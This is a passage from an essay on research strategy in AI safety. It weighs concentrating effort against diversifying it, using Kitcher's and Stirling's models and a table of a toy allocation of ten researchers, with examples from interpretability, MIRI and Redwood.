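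The comparison is unusually good because the researchers had an outside standard instead of relying on the communities' own opinions. It doesn't prove that centralization causes errors, since some subjects may be both harder to study and more likely to attract a small group of specialists. Replicable results can also be false. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, a theoretical study, found that a higher rate of reproducible results did not in itself bring scientists closer to the truth.

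No one has done a similar study of AI safety, and most of the field's claims have no uniform set of measurements to compare them with. The finding is most relevant to subjects such as scheming, where critics have complained that a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers. It is also a reason to welcome a seventh interpretability organization, provided that it doesn't take its methods and staff from the other six.

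### The case for concentrating

A field can also spread itself too thin. Stirling points out that diversity usually has a price, because it means supporting options that look worse and giving up some of the benefits of common standards and large scale. Changing the assumptions in the example of the ten researchers shows when that price is too high:

| Assumption | All ten on A | Seven on A, three on B |
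|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| B can work only if A can | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Little time, so each researcher has a 10% chance instead of 30% | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| A method needs many people before it makes progress | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| The researchers have ranked the methods the wrong way round | 0.49 | 0.74 |

In the second row, B depends on an assumption that A also needs, so the three people working on B provide no insurance if that assumption is wrong. How much the topics differ therefore matters as much as how many there are. Three ways of reading directions in a model's activity may be a weaker hedge than one approach that doesn't need to read the activity.

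The third row represents a field that expects very powerful AI within a few years. When each person is unlikely to succeed in the time available, a tenth researcher on the best method still adds a lot, so it is better to keep all ten on it. But with twenty researchers and the same 10% chance each, putting fifteen on A and five on B is slightly better than putting all twenty on A. Short timelines are therefore a weaker argument for concentrating on one method now than they were when the field had a few dozen people.

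The fourth row uses a formula from Kitcher, in which a method progresses slowly until enough people work on it, then quickly. Research that needs shared software, data or test cases, such as Redwood's circuit in GPT-2 or the phage group's seven viruses, often works like this. Shared problems are particularly important for newcomers. Someone with twelve weeks at MATS can extend a line of research that already has tools and a mentor, but would struggle to start a new one. Researchers who all work on unrelated problems may also have nobody qualified to find their mistakes.

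The last row is the best argument for the other side. Concentrating on one method does slightly better than dividing the work when researchers have chosen the right method, but much worse when they haven't. Even when time is short, a seven-to-three split is better if there is more than about a one-in-five chance that they have ranked the methods in the wrong order. AI safety researchers have little reason to be more than about 80% sure of their ranking, since MIRI and Google DeepMind's interpretability team have both given up what were once their main approaches.

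Dividing the work can mean assigning several researchers to one idea, because some methods need a minimum number of people. A single person who tries such a method will fail and may discredit it. Kitcher's solution was the laboratory director, who can move a whole group to a neglected method at once. Small independent organizations can do the same, as Redwood did when it turned to AI control. The theorists who left MIRI in 2024 had no such organization to support them.
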